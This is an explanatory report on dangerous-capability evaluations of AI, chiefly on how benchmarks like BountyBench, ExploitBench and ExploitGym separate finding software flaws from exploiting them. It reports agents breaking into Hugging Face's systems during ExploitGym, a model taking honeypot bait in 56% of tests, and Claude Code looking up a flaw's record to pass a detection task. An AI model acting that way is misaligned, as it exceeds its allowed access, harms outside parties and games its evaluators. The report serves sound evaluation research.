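# Discovery and execution as separate stages in evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

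## Why evaluators divide a dangerous capability into stages

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network, helping to build a weapon or manipulating people on a large scale. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. A capable model may refuse to help, but someone may later find a way around the refusal, so evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards before testing what it can do.

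Many harmful tasks have two stages, which evaluators often test separately. In the discovery stage, someone finds or recognises an opportunity, such as a flaw in a program, a workable plan, or a person open to persuasion. In the execution stage, someone uses a known opportunity to cause harm or, in a test, a stand-in for harm. A stage score is a model's success rate on one stage tested alone. In an end-to-end test, the model receives only a goal and must complete every stage itself.

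### Who runs the evaluations, and for which decisions

Developers test their own models, to which they have the deepest access. Government bodies also test them, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Independent evaluators, some of them security companies, do similar work. Shevlane and colleagues want the results to inform decisions about whether to begin or continue training a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders about its risks, and how tightly to secure it.

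*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing a test by working backwards from a decision. In its worked example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system, and fears that it would enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure. The next step is to list the abilities the model would have to supply in that scenario, and the last is to set the threshold above which each ability counts as dangerous. Ordinary software developers would need more help with some parts of an attack than with others, so this list is already close to a list of stages.

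In September 2026, evaluation results led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first it had placed at that level, after experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and build a working attack from them. OpenAI at first planned to open the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

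### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, but a house can illustrate it. Suppose a woman has locked herself out and notices that the kitchen window does not latch. The faulty latch is a vulnerability, which in computing means a flaw in software. A way of getting in through that window, such as standing on a garden chair and pushing one corner, is an exploit, a working way of using the flaw to gain access or control. If nobody in the household knew about the latch, it is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who could repair it. If the household had been told about the latch but had not repaired it, it is an N-day, a flaw already disclosed but still open wherever people have not fixed it.

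Discovery and execution require different abilities. Someone who notices a loose latch on a kitchen window may be unable to climb in because the window is too high or too small, while someone who could climb through any window might not notice the loose latch.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, used to compare models. It is saturated when models score too high for evaluators to tell them apart. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was also worried that the benchmark's material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent, serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these known vulnerabilities (N-days), Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones (zero-days), so the test of execution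 became partly a test of discovery.

The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. Experimenters measure it by giving some participants the model and others only a tool such as a search engine. Autonomy is how much of a task the model completes without human help. A model can offer uplift with little autonomy, for instance by giving a beginner good advice on a task the model could not finish alone.

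### From the kill chain to tests of AI

The practice of dividing an attack into stages came to computer security from the armed forces. US military doctrine breaks the targeting of an adversary into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The sequence has the name "kill chain" because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to computer intrusions. The three worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their version has seven phases in a fixed order:

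1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packages an exploit together with malicious software.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: a channel opens between the foothold and the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, most often stealing data.

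Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders. An intruder has to get through all seven phases, so a defender can stop the attack by stopping any one of them. They illustrate this with a campaign of three intrusion attempts over seven months. In the December attempt, the attackers had a zero-day exploit that the defenders had no protection against, but the attempt failed because the defenders blocked the delivery.

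The seven phases do not include finding a software flaw. During reconnaissance the attacker studies people, organisations and technology, and by weaponization the attacker already has an exploit. This division suits defenders, who encounter the exploit only when it arrives, but it suits AI evaluators less well because finding the flaw is something a model might do.

In 2013, the American non-profit research organisation MITRE began ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of intruders' behaviour. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to exercises in which one team imitated known intruders inside a monitored part of MITRE's own network while another tried to detect them. The first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as obtaining login details, and a technique is a way of reaching it. The early catalogue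 dealt mainly with what intruders do once they are inside, and in 2017 MITRE added a companion for the steps before the exploit.

MITRE points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its tactics have no fixed order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, whereas the kill chain is a sequence. This difference matters when combining stage scores, because an attacker who fails at one stage of a strict chain fails overall, but may have a way round that stage if the stages are optional or interchangeable.

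AI researchers adopted both the kill chain and ATT&CK. Under "cyber-offense", Shevlane and colleagues listed discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and making good decisions once inside a network as separate abilities. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) names its seven attack steps after those in the kill chain, sorts ATT&CK's categories under them, and analyses what AI adds at each step. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses attack chains to look for the stages that hold attackers back.

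The divisions are rougher outside computing. For biological threats, the division is between having a plan and being able to carry it out with real materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats these separately. It states that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people who want biological weapons. For influence operations, the corresponding division is between finding a receptive audience and a message for it, and changing what people believe or do, though this is more of an analogy than an established model. Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion and weapons acquisition as capabilities without dividing either into stages.

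### Cost, safety and a more informative score

An end-to-end test comes closest to what a decision maker wants to know. Evaluators do run such tests, but they are expensive to build. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. It represents a company whose defences follow good practice and contain no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether models could both discover and exploit a path through the range. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reported that experts spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. The test was therefore close to saturation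 the first time anyone used it on the newest models.

Single-stage tests cost much less. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained security puzzles in which the solver retrieves a hidden piece of text to prove success, and evaluators can adapt them from public competitions. AISI started with these public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on to its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks. The cheaper tests therefore leave out some of the conditions that decide whether a real attack works.

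Smaller tests can also be safer. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a collection of dangerous tasks is useful to anyone who wants to train a harmful model, and that a test can affect bystanders. Before GPT-4's release, for example, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. A test of one stage can end well before anyone could be harmed. The evaluator can put a flawed program on an isolated machine or, in biology, grade a written answer without anyone making what it describes.

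But a narrow task does not guarantee containment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of exploit development, broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with simulated security infrastructure as bait. Without production safeguards, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

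Finally, dividing a capability into stages shows where a model fails. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Under a pass rate alone, a model that always fails at step 3 would score the same as one that always fails at step 31, though a decision maker would want to tell them apart. How far a model gets also depends partly on its computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance kept rising as they used more computing power, with no plateau at the levels tested.

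A count of completed steps also doesn't show whether a model could do the steps it never reached. A model stuck at step 10 might be able to do all the later ones. To find out, the evaluator has to supply the result of step 10 and start the model from there, which amounts to testing a later stage separately.

Some evaluators publish narrow and broad scores side by side. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 "atomic" challenges, each a well-defined task, at least once. On a suite of complete attack workflows, where the model also has to plan and recover from its own failures, its average success rate was 59%. Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of joining the stages together, and part may come from the scoring, since solving a task at least once is an easier standard than a success rate averaged over attempts.

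### How common the practice is

By early 2026, stage-by-stage analysis was common among the large AI developers. The best single piece of evidence is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. According to the Forum, developers draw on the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK to describe how an attack would unfold, and may then look for the stages where AI assistance would matter most. Evaluators can use capture-the-flag exercises to measure an agent at different stages of an attack.

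In the PDF of its report, the Frontier Model Forum writes that companies "should" articulate clear kill chains, but in the web version it writes that they "often" do. The practice is probably widespread but not universal.

The Forum's categories do not always separate discovery from execution. It treats "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" as one domain of testing, so a single score in that domain may mix the two. The nine benchmarks that it says members cite include SWE-bench Verified, which consists of ordinary software-repair tasks. A firm that relies on this benchmark to judge cyber risk is inferring cyber ability from skill at software repair. The Forum advises against basing a decision on any single evaluation, and it lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question.

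Such inferences can fail in both directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often seem more useful in tests than in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of the opposite error, since the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. An evaluator may make both errors with the same model, overrating what it would achieve against an alert defender and, with a poor scaffold, underrating what more skilful users could do with it.

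The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is a high score for discovery, but it does not show how many of those flaws the agent could have turned into working exploits, or how many of those exploits would have led to a successful attack.

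## Where discovery ends and execution begins

The same work can count as discovery in one test and as execution in another, depending on where the evaluator draws the boundary. The evaluator does this by choosing what counts as success and by choosing the handover, which is the information the model gets at the start of a stage. In the locked house example, the evaluator could give the model only the address, add that one window is faulty, or say that the kitchen window does not latch. Success could mean naming the right window, opening it, or getting into the kitchen.

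In a pure discovery test, the model receives a target and has to find a flaw in it, while in a pure execution test it receives a flaw and has to produce an attack or a harmless stand-in for one. Few published tests are purely one or the other, and their names don't reliably indicate what they measure.

### When the proof of a flaw is an exploit

The most explicit definitions come from Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research. Its authors work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities. They define four tasks by input, output and a test of correctness. Two of the tasks concern repairs, and the other two are these:

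- **Discover.** The system starts from a codebase, a compiled program or a running service, and nobody points it to a candidate. It has to report weaknesses and their locations. A report is correct if the software's maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms a real vulnerability.
- **Validate.** The system starts from a candidate vulnerability, whatever its source. It has to give a verdict and, if the candidate is real, a proof. It is correct if it confirms real candidates and rejects false ones.

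Lbath and colleagues count any proof that a flaw is real as validation, including a working exploit, and they group validation under discovery. Their assessment ends there and doesn't cover using the exploit to break into a system. ExploitBench, by contrast, measures the exploit itself and gives credit in steps between triggering a flaw and taking control.

Both choices make sense for the people they serve. A maintainer needs to know which reports to believe, and the share that turns out to be real varies widely. Lbath and colleagues cite figures from about 5% at the software project curl in 2025 to 97% at another project, wolfSSL. A working exploit proves to the maintainer that the flaw exists, while for an attacker it is the first thing that can do damage. But an evaluator who takes a "discovery" score from one source and an "execution" score from another may be counting the work of building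 the exploit twice.

The definitions also don't specify the denominator for a percentage score. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision, the share of reported findings that are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. Claude Mythos Preview did very well by this measure. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of its 1,752 assessed findings. A benchmark with a fixed list of known flaws can instead measure recall, the share of those flaws that the system finds. A system that correctly reported one flaw and nothing else would have perfect precision but very low recall if the list were long.

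### A detection score that includes exploitation

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems, with three tasks for each flaw. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting or repairing these flaws.

For Detect, the agent receives the code, access to any running server, and login details where they apply. It must find a flaw and submit a program that exploits it. The evaluator runs the program on the current version of the system and on repaired versions, each with one known flaw fixed. If the program works on the current version but fails on a repaired one, the agent must have used the flaw fixed in that version. A program that visibly breaks the system, for instance by making the server unavailable, also counts.

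For Exploit, the agent also receives the original report on one specific flaw, a script that checks for the intended result, and any other information it needs. The program it writes must pass the script's check on the current version of the system and fail it on the repaired version. For Patch, the agent receives details of the flaw and must change the code so that a prepared exploit stops working while the system still passes its ordinary tests.

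BountyBench's Detect task requires a working exploit, so it is closer to a small end-to-end test than to a test of finding alone. In the survey's terms, it combines "discover" with "validate". The Exploit task is nearly the same as the survey's "validate", except that every candidate is real, so the agent never has to reject one. Zhang and colleagues compare Exploit to the work a company does when it reproduces a reported flaw.

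Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Detect divided by Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 26% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 15% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 9% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 7% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 7% |
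| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 6% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0% |

These scores come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to current ones, but they are still useful for understanding what the test measures. With 40 tasks, 12.5% is five flaws and 5% is two, so small differences in the first column are not meaningful.

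Both tasks require a working exploit, so this requirement cannot by itself make Detect harder than Exploit. But it means that Detect doesn't count flaws that an agent found and failed to exploit. If agents exploit the flaws they find themselves as often as the flaws described to them, the Detect score is the share of flaws found multiplied by the Exploit score. Dividing the Detect score by the Exploit score then gives the share found, which is 26% for Codex CLI with o3-high. On that assumption, if Detect had required only finding the flaw, the 35-point gap between this agent's two scores would have been about 14 points smaller. For the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 62-point gap would have been about 2 points smaller.

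On this assumption, most of the gap comes from finding flaws. But the assumption is generous to the agents, because the Exploit task gives them a report that often includes steps for reproducing the flaw, and a script that specifies the exact result to aim for. An agent that found the flaw itself would have neither the report nor the script.

Detect gives credit for any known flaw in that version of the system, which makes the task easier. But an agent that finds a real flaw missing from the benchmark's list may get no credit unless its exploit breaks something the evaluator monitors.

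### How much a description is worth

An older paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), measured finding and exploiting flaws separately. It tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws that were already public, using a simple 91-line scaffold with a web browser, a terminal and a few other tools. The agent could read the public description of the flaw in one condition but not in the other.

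When given a description of each vulnerability, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate over all attempts was 40%. The other nine language models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one (7%). Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when given a description of each. In a follow-up without the descriptions, it still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases (33.3%), but exploited only one of those five. Ten of its 14 failures therefore came before it had identified the flaw, and four came after.

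This casts doubt on the calculation in the BountyBench table. The same division would give GPT-4 a finding rate of 8%, but its measured rate was 33%. If Codex CLI with o3-high, like GPT-4, exploited only a fifth of the flaws it found, it would have found 62.5% of them, and the requirement for a working exploit would account for the whole gap. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from five flaws and a different model. But the BountyBench scores could reflect mostly a failure to find flaws, mostly a failure to exploit the ones found, or anything in between.

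A description probably helps an agent that has already identified the flaw because identifying a flaw can mean little more than naming it correctly, while a public description may specify where it is and what triggers it. The scaffold mattered too. Without a description, the agent typically picked one kind of attack and tried variations of it without going back to try another. It took about as many actions as it did with the description, although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues thought that a planning component and subordinate agents would help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that a follow-up study got teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had described to them. The survey's summary of the first experiment gives the 87% but omits the description and the 7%.

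Which of the two figures matters depends on the attacker. The descriptions are public, so anyone attacking an unpatched system can use the same kind of description GPT-4 was given in the first condition, but someone looking for an unknown flaw has no description to work from.

BountyBench varies the handover more finely, in four levels:

1. no information about the flaw, which is the standard Detect task
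2. the kind of flaw, from a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration
3. the kind of flaw and the title of the report
4. the whole report, which is the Exploit task.

Agents did better when they received more information about the flaw. The eight agents completed Detect tasks worth $18,705 in rewards when told only the kind of flaw, compared with $9,700 when given no information. Telling them the kind is fairly realistic, because the list of kinds has fewer than 1,000 entries and an attacker with enough computing power could try them all. Giving them the flaw's title is less realistic, because only someone who already knew about the flaw could have written it. EVMbench, a benchmark of flaws in blockchain programs, also includes experiments with hints.

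Evaluators can hand over more information than they intend. In one BountyBench task at the third level, the title contained the flaw's public identification number. Claude Code, which could fetch web pages, used the number to look up the official account of how the flaw worked, and the automated scoring counted this as a successful detection.

### Knowing that there is something to find

Most tests reveal that a flaw exists, even when they don't describe it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt". A capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, so the solver never has to decide whether a target is worth attacking or when to give up. A real attacker faces many machines that may have no usable flaw, and loses any time spent on those that don't.

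PACEbench has four scenarios, all scored by whether the agent retrieves a hidden text within five attempts. The first has 17 known flaws, each on its own machine. The second has several services side by side, and the agent does not know in advance how many are vulnerable. Some of its networks include up-to-date, securely configured applications as distractors. The third requires the agent to use one compromised machine to reach the next. In the fourth, a firewall protects the vulnerable application.

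All six models that solved anything did worse in the second scenario than in the first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, fell from 41% to 26%, GPT-5-mini from 35% to 26%, and o4-mini from 29% to 16%. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the benign machines.

The design does not really support this. According to the benchmark's appendix, only two of the seven networks in the second scenario contain any benign services, and 15 of the scenario's 19 vulnerable services are in networks where every service is vulnerable. The main text contradicts the appendix by giving one of these fully vulnerable networks as its example of a target hidden among benign machines. The step limits are also a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. Agents had 80 steps for a single flaw in the first scenario but 150 for a whole network in the second, which is 50 per flaw in a network with three.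 The presumption of guilt is a good objection to most benchmarks, but PACEbench doesn't measure how much difference it makes.

The fourth scenario is hard to classify for a different reason. Exploiting the known, simple flaw behind the firewall is execution, but the agent first had to discover a new way past the firewall, which ran the latest stable version and had no publicly known weakness. An attacker who already has one flaw may therefore have to discover a second to carry out an attack on a defended target. None of the seven models succeeded. Much stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range.

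### An excerpt or a whole codebase

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and built a working exploit for it. In response, the security company AISLE, which runs its own system for finding and repairing flaws, tested much smaller models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the vulnerable function, added some context about what it did and where its data came from, and asked eight models to assess its security. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The models differed sharply on a subtler flaw from another operating system, OpenBSD. One reconstructed the whole problem, while another said the code was robust.

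Fort concludes that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system around the model, not in the model. AISLE builds such systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Many readers objected that the test had skipped the hard part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models had been told which code to look at and given hints about what was wrong with it. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw.

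The objection has two parts. First, someone has to choose the function from millions of lines of code. Second, a test in which every excerpt contains a flaw can't measure false alarms, so a model that always answers "vulnerable" gets full marks. After an outside critic raised the second point, AISLE ran the test again on both the original function and the repaired one. The models detected the flaw in the original every time. Of the six models that assessed the repaired function three times, only one labelled it safe in all three runs, and three never did.

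False alarms matter much more when a model searches a whole codebase than when it examines an excerpt. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 350 false reports, and someone would have to separate the real flaws from the false ones.

Fort had already conceded much of this in the original post, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan and noting that they had no tools and never ran any code. But Fort also argued that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in the same way, so the model examines a small piece of code with some context. Anthropic's scaffold ranks files by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws before Mythos reads them.

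AISLE then tried to show this in practice. Fort's *System Over Model* presents a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model, first for a summary, then for a search, and then for several rounds of sceptical review. On the complete 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired version, they raised a false alarm about it in only one of 18 runs. This result on repaired code is much better than before, probably because of the scaffold.

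AISLE next ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings passed the automated review. Using coding assistants, AISLE's staff examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. The project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

This answers the search part of the objection for at least some flaws, because cheap models can find real bugs in a large codebase if a scaffold shows them every file. It only partly answers the concern about false alarms, because people and stronger AI tools did the last round of sorting, and nobody checked most of the surviving findings. Fort also expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about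 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE's own success rate with one of these models had been two runs in three, so a miss by that model is not very surprising.

The argument later moved away from small models. In the LessWrong comments on the same essay, Fort called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and pointed to the record of AISLE's full system. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that this system had found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished its own scan.

 

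APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a scaffold in which a central agent keeps a journal and decides which specialised agent to send next. The scaffold found previously unknown flaws in widely used software with publicly available models, one of them open-weight. In such cases the score measures the model and the scaffold together. A small model that finds a flaw with a good scaffold may find nothing without it, and an attacker would need both.

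### Ability and willingness

A model can also fail a stage by refusing to attempt it. In BountyBench, Codex CLI with o3-high refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, while the custom agent with the same model refused 0.37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from Codex CLI's built-in instructions, which require the agent to be "safe". Their own prompt presented the work as a cybersecurity expert's search for bug bounties.

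The agent that refused more often still scored higher on all three tasks, so its scaffold must have helped more than its refusals hurt. Its scores probably understate what it could do if it never refused.

A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 solved nothing in PACEbench, and its responses were extremely slow. Liu and colleagues treat the score as an outlier and suggest that the cause was either technical trouble at the company providing access or strong safety guardrails. In BountyBench, the same model exploited 37.5% of the flaws described to it, which supports treating its PACEbench score as an outlier. The tasks differ, but a model that can do this could probably exploit at least one of PACEbench's 17 single flaws.

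Refusals may distort the comparison between stages. A model might refuse to write a working exploit, which looks like an attack, more often than it refuses to look for mistakes in code, which resembles ordinary software work. Its execution score would then fall for reasons unrelated to skill, and the gap between the stages would look wider than it is. Tests of persuasion need a related distinction between whether a model tries to persuade and whether it succeeds.

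### Questions to ask of a stage score

Before comparing two stage scores, or using one to judge a risk, a reader should be able to answer the following:

- What did the model receive, counting hints in the prompt, material it could look up, and any narrowing done by the scaffold?
- Would the attacker in question have the same information, or a cheap way of getting it?
- Did the model know that there was a flaw, and did the test include targets without one?
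- What counted as success: naming a flaw, proving it, or gaining control? Who or what checked?
- Is the score a share of the flaws that existed or of the reports that the model made, and how many attempts did it have?
- How often did the model refuse, and did the evaluator count refusals as failures?

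## From triggering a flaw to taking control: execution tests in software

When Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of known flaws, they recorded only whether each attack worked. For complex programs such as browsers, that result leaves out most of the steps in an attack. An attacker who knows about a flaw first has to write an input that reaches the faulty code, and then one that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. A crash disrupts the program but doesn't give the attacker control of it. For that, the attacker has to turn the misbehaviour into a way of reading and changing the program's memory, get past the defences around that memory, and make the program run the attacker's own instructions (arbitrary code execution). Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how far AI agents get through these steps when they start with a known flaw or a strong clue to one.

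### Sixteen capabilities in a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. The grading software checks for 16 capabilities without any human or AI judge, and changes its secret values every time so that an agent can't pass by copying an earlier answer.

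The capabilities form five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox, gaining control over memory outside it, and taking over the program's execution. The sandbox is a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's objects, meant to stop a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the browser.

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each model reached a tier in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only code execution, the highest capability in the top tier.

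| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside sandbox | Control outside sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
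| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a weak measure of skill, because the patch shows which lines to reach. The other columns show differences in skill between the models. All except Mythos Preview were publicly available in May 2026. The better public models triggered more than half of the flaws but almost never escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.5 came closest, reaching code execution on one flaw with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold.

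The sandbox was the hardest step even for Mythos Preview, the strongest model, although it got past the sandbox far more often than the others. According to the table, it gained control inside the sandbox for 35 flaws and outside it for 21, a success rate of 60%, compared with 95% for the step before and 86% for the step after. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary inside the ladder, but they are describing the 21 flaws for which it had already got out of the sandbox.

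The public models did best on flaws in the part of V8 that handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and made little progress on flaws in V8's optimising compiler. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds.

In a second arm of the experiment, the scaffold sent the agent reminders to submit partial work, warnings when the budget was running low, and requests to continue if it stopped early. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, and about three times as many technical failures cut its runs short. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws instead of 18.

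*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as exploited if Mythos Preview succeeded in either arm, which gives 21 of 41. It follows that Mythos Preview exploited 13 flaws in both arms, five only without coaching and three only with it. The second arm raised the number of attempts per flaw from three to six, so the rise from 18 flaws without coaching to 21 overall may come mostly from the extra attempts. For a typical flaw that Mythos Preview exploited without coaching, two of the three runs succeeded.

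Even the top score falls short of a complete attack. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic compare code execution in V8 to taking control of one browser tab. Lee and Brumley also leave out two things a real attacker would need to do: turn the exploit into something useful that security software doesn't catch, and make it work when the target's exact version is uncertain.

One result did surprise them as specialists. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for a 2023 flaw had once discussed a plan for exploiting that flaw and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the plan, and its exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

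### A larger test, with the defences off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 flaws, of which 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Unlike in ExploitBench, the agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. It gets the source code and a description, but not the patch. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a protected piece of text.

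In the main experiment, the standard defences were off. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent retrieved the text and an AI judge concluded that the agent had used the flaw it was given. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and retested each agent on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Used the given flaw | Used any flaw | Used the given flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
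| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5% of the total. Even a perfect attacker could not have scored 100%, because some flaws can crash a program but cannot be used to control it. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that they thought 60–70% of the flaws permitted code execution with the defences off. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

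The defences include shuffling where a program's code and data sit in memory, placing secret values that reveal tampering, and V8's sandbox. With them on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The defences therefore widened Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, from about 1.3 times as many successes to about 2.1 times as many.

The pattern varied by target. In V8, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes with the defences on, while GPT-5.5 kept only 3 of 27, which fits the ExploitBench result that few models could escape the sandbox. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 had more successes than Mythos Preview both without the defences (22 to 12) and with them (8 to 3).

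These reruns probably make the defences look more effective than they are. An agent that succeeded once may fail the second time by chance, and Wang and colleagues do not report a repeat with the defences still off.

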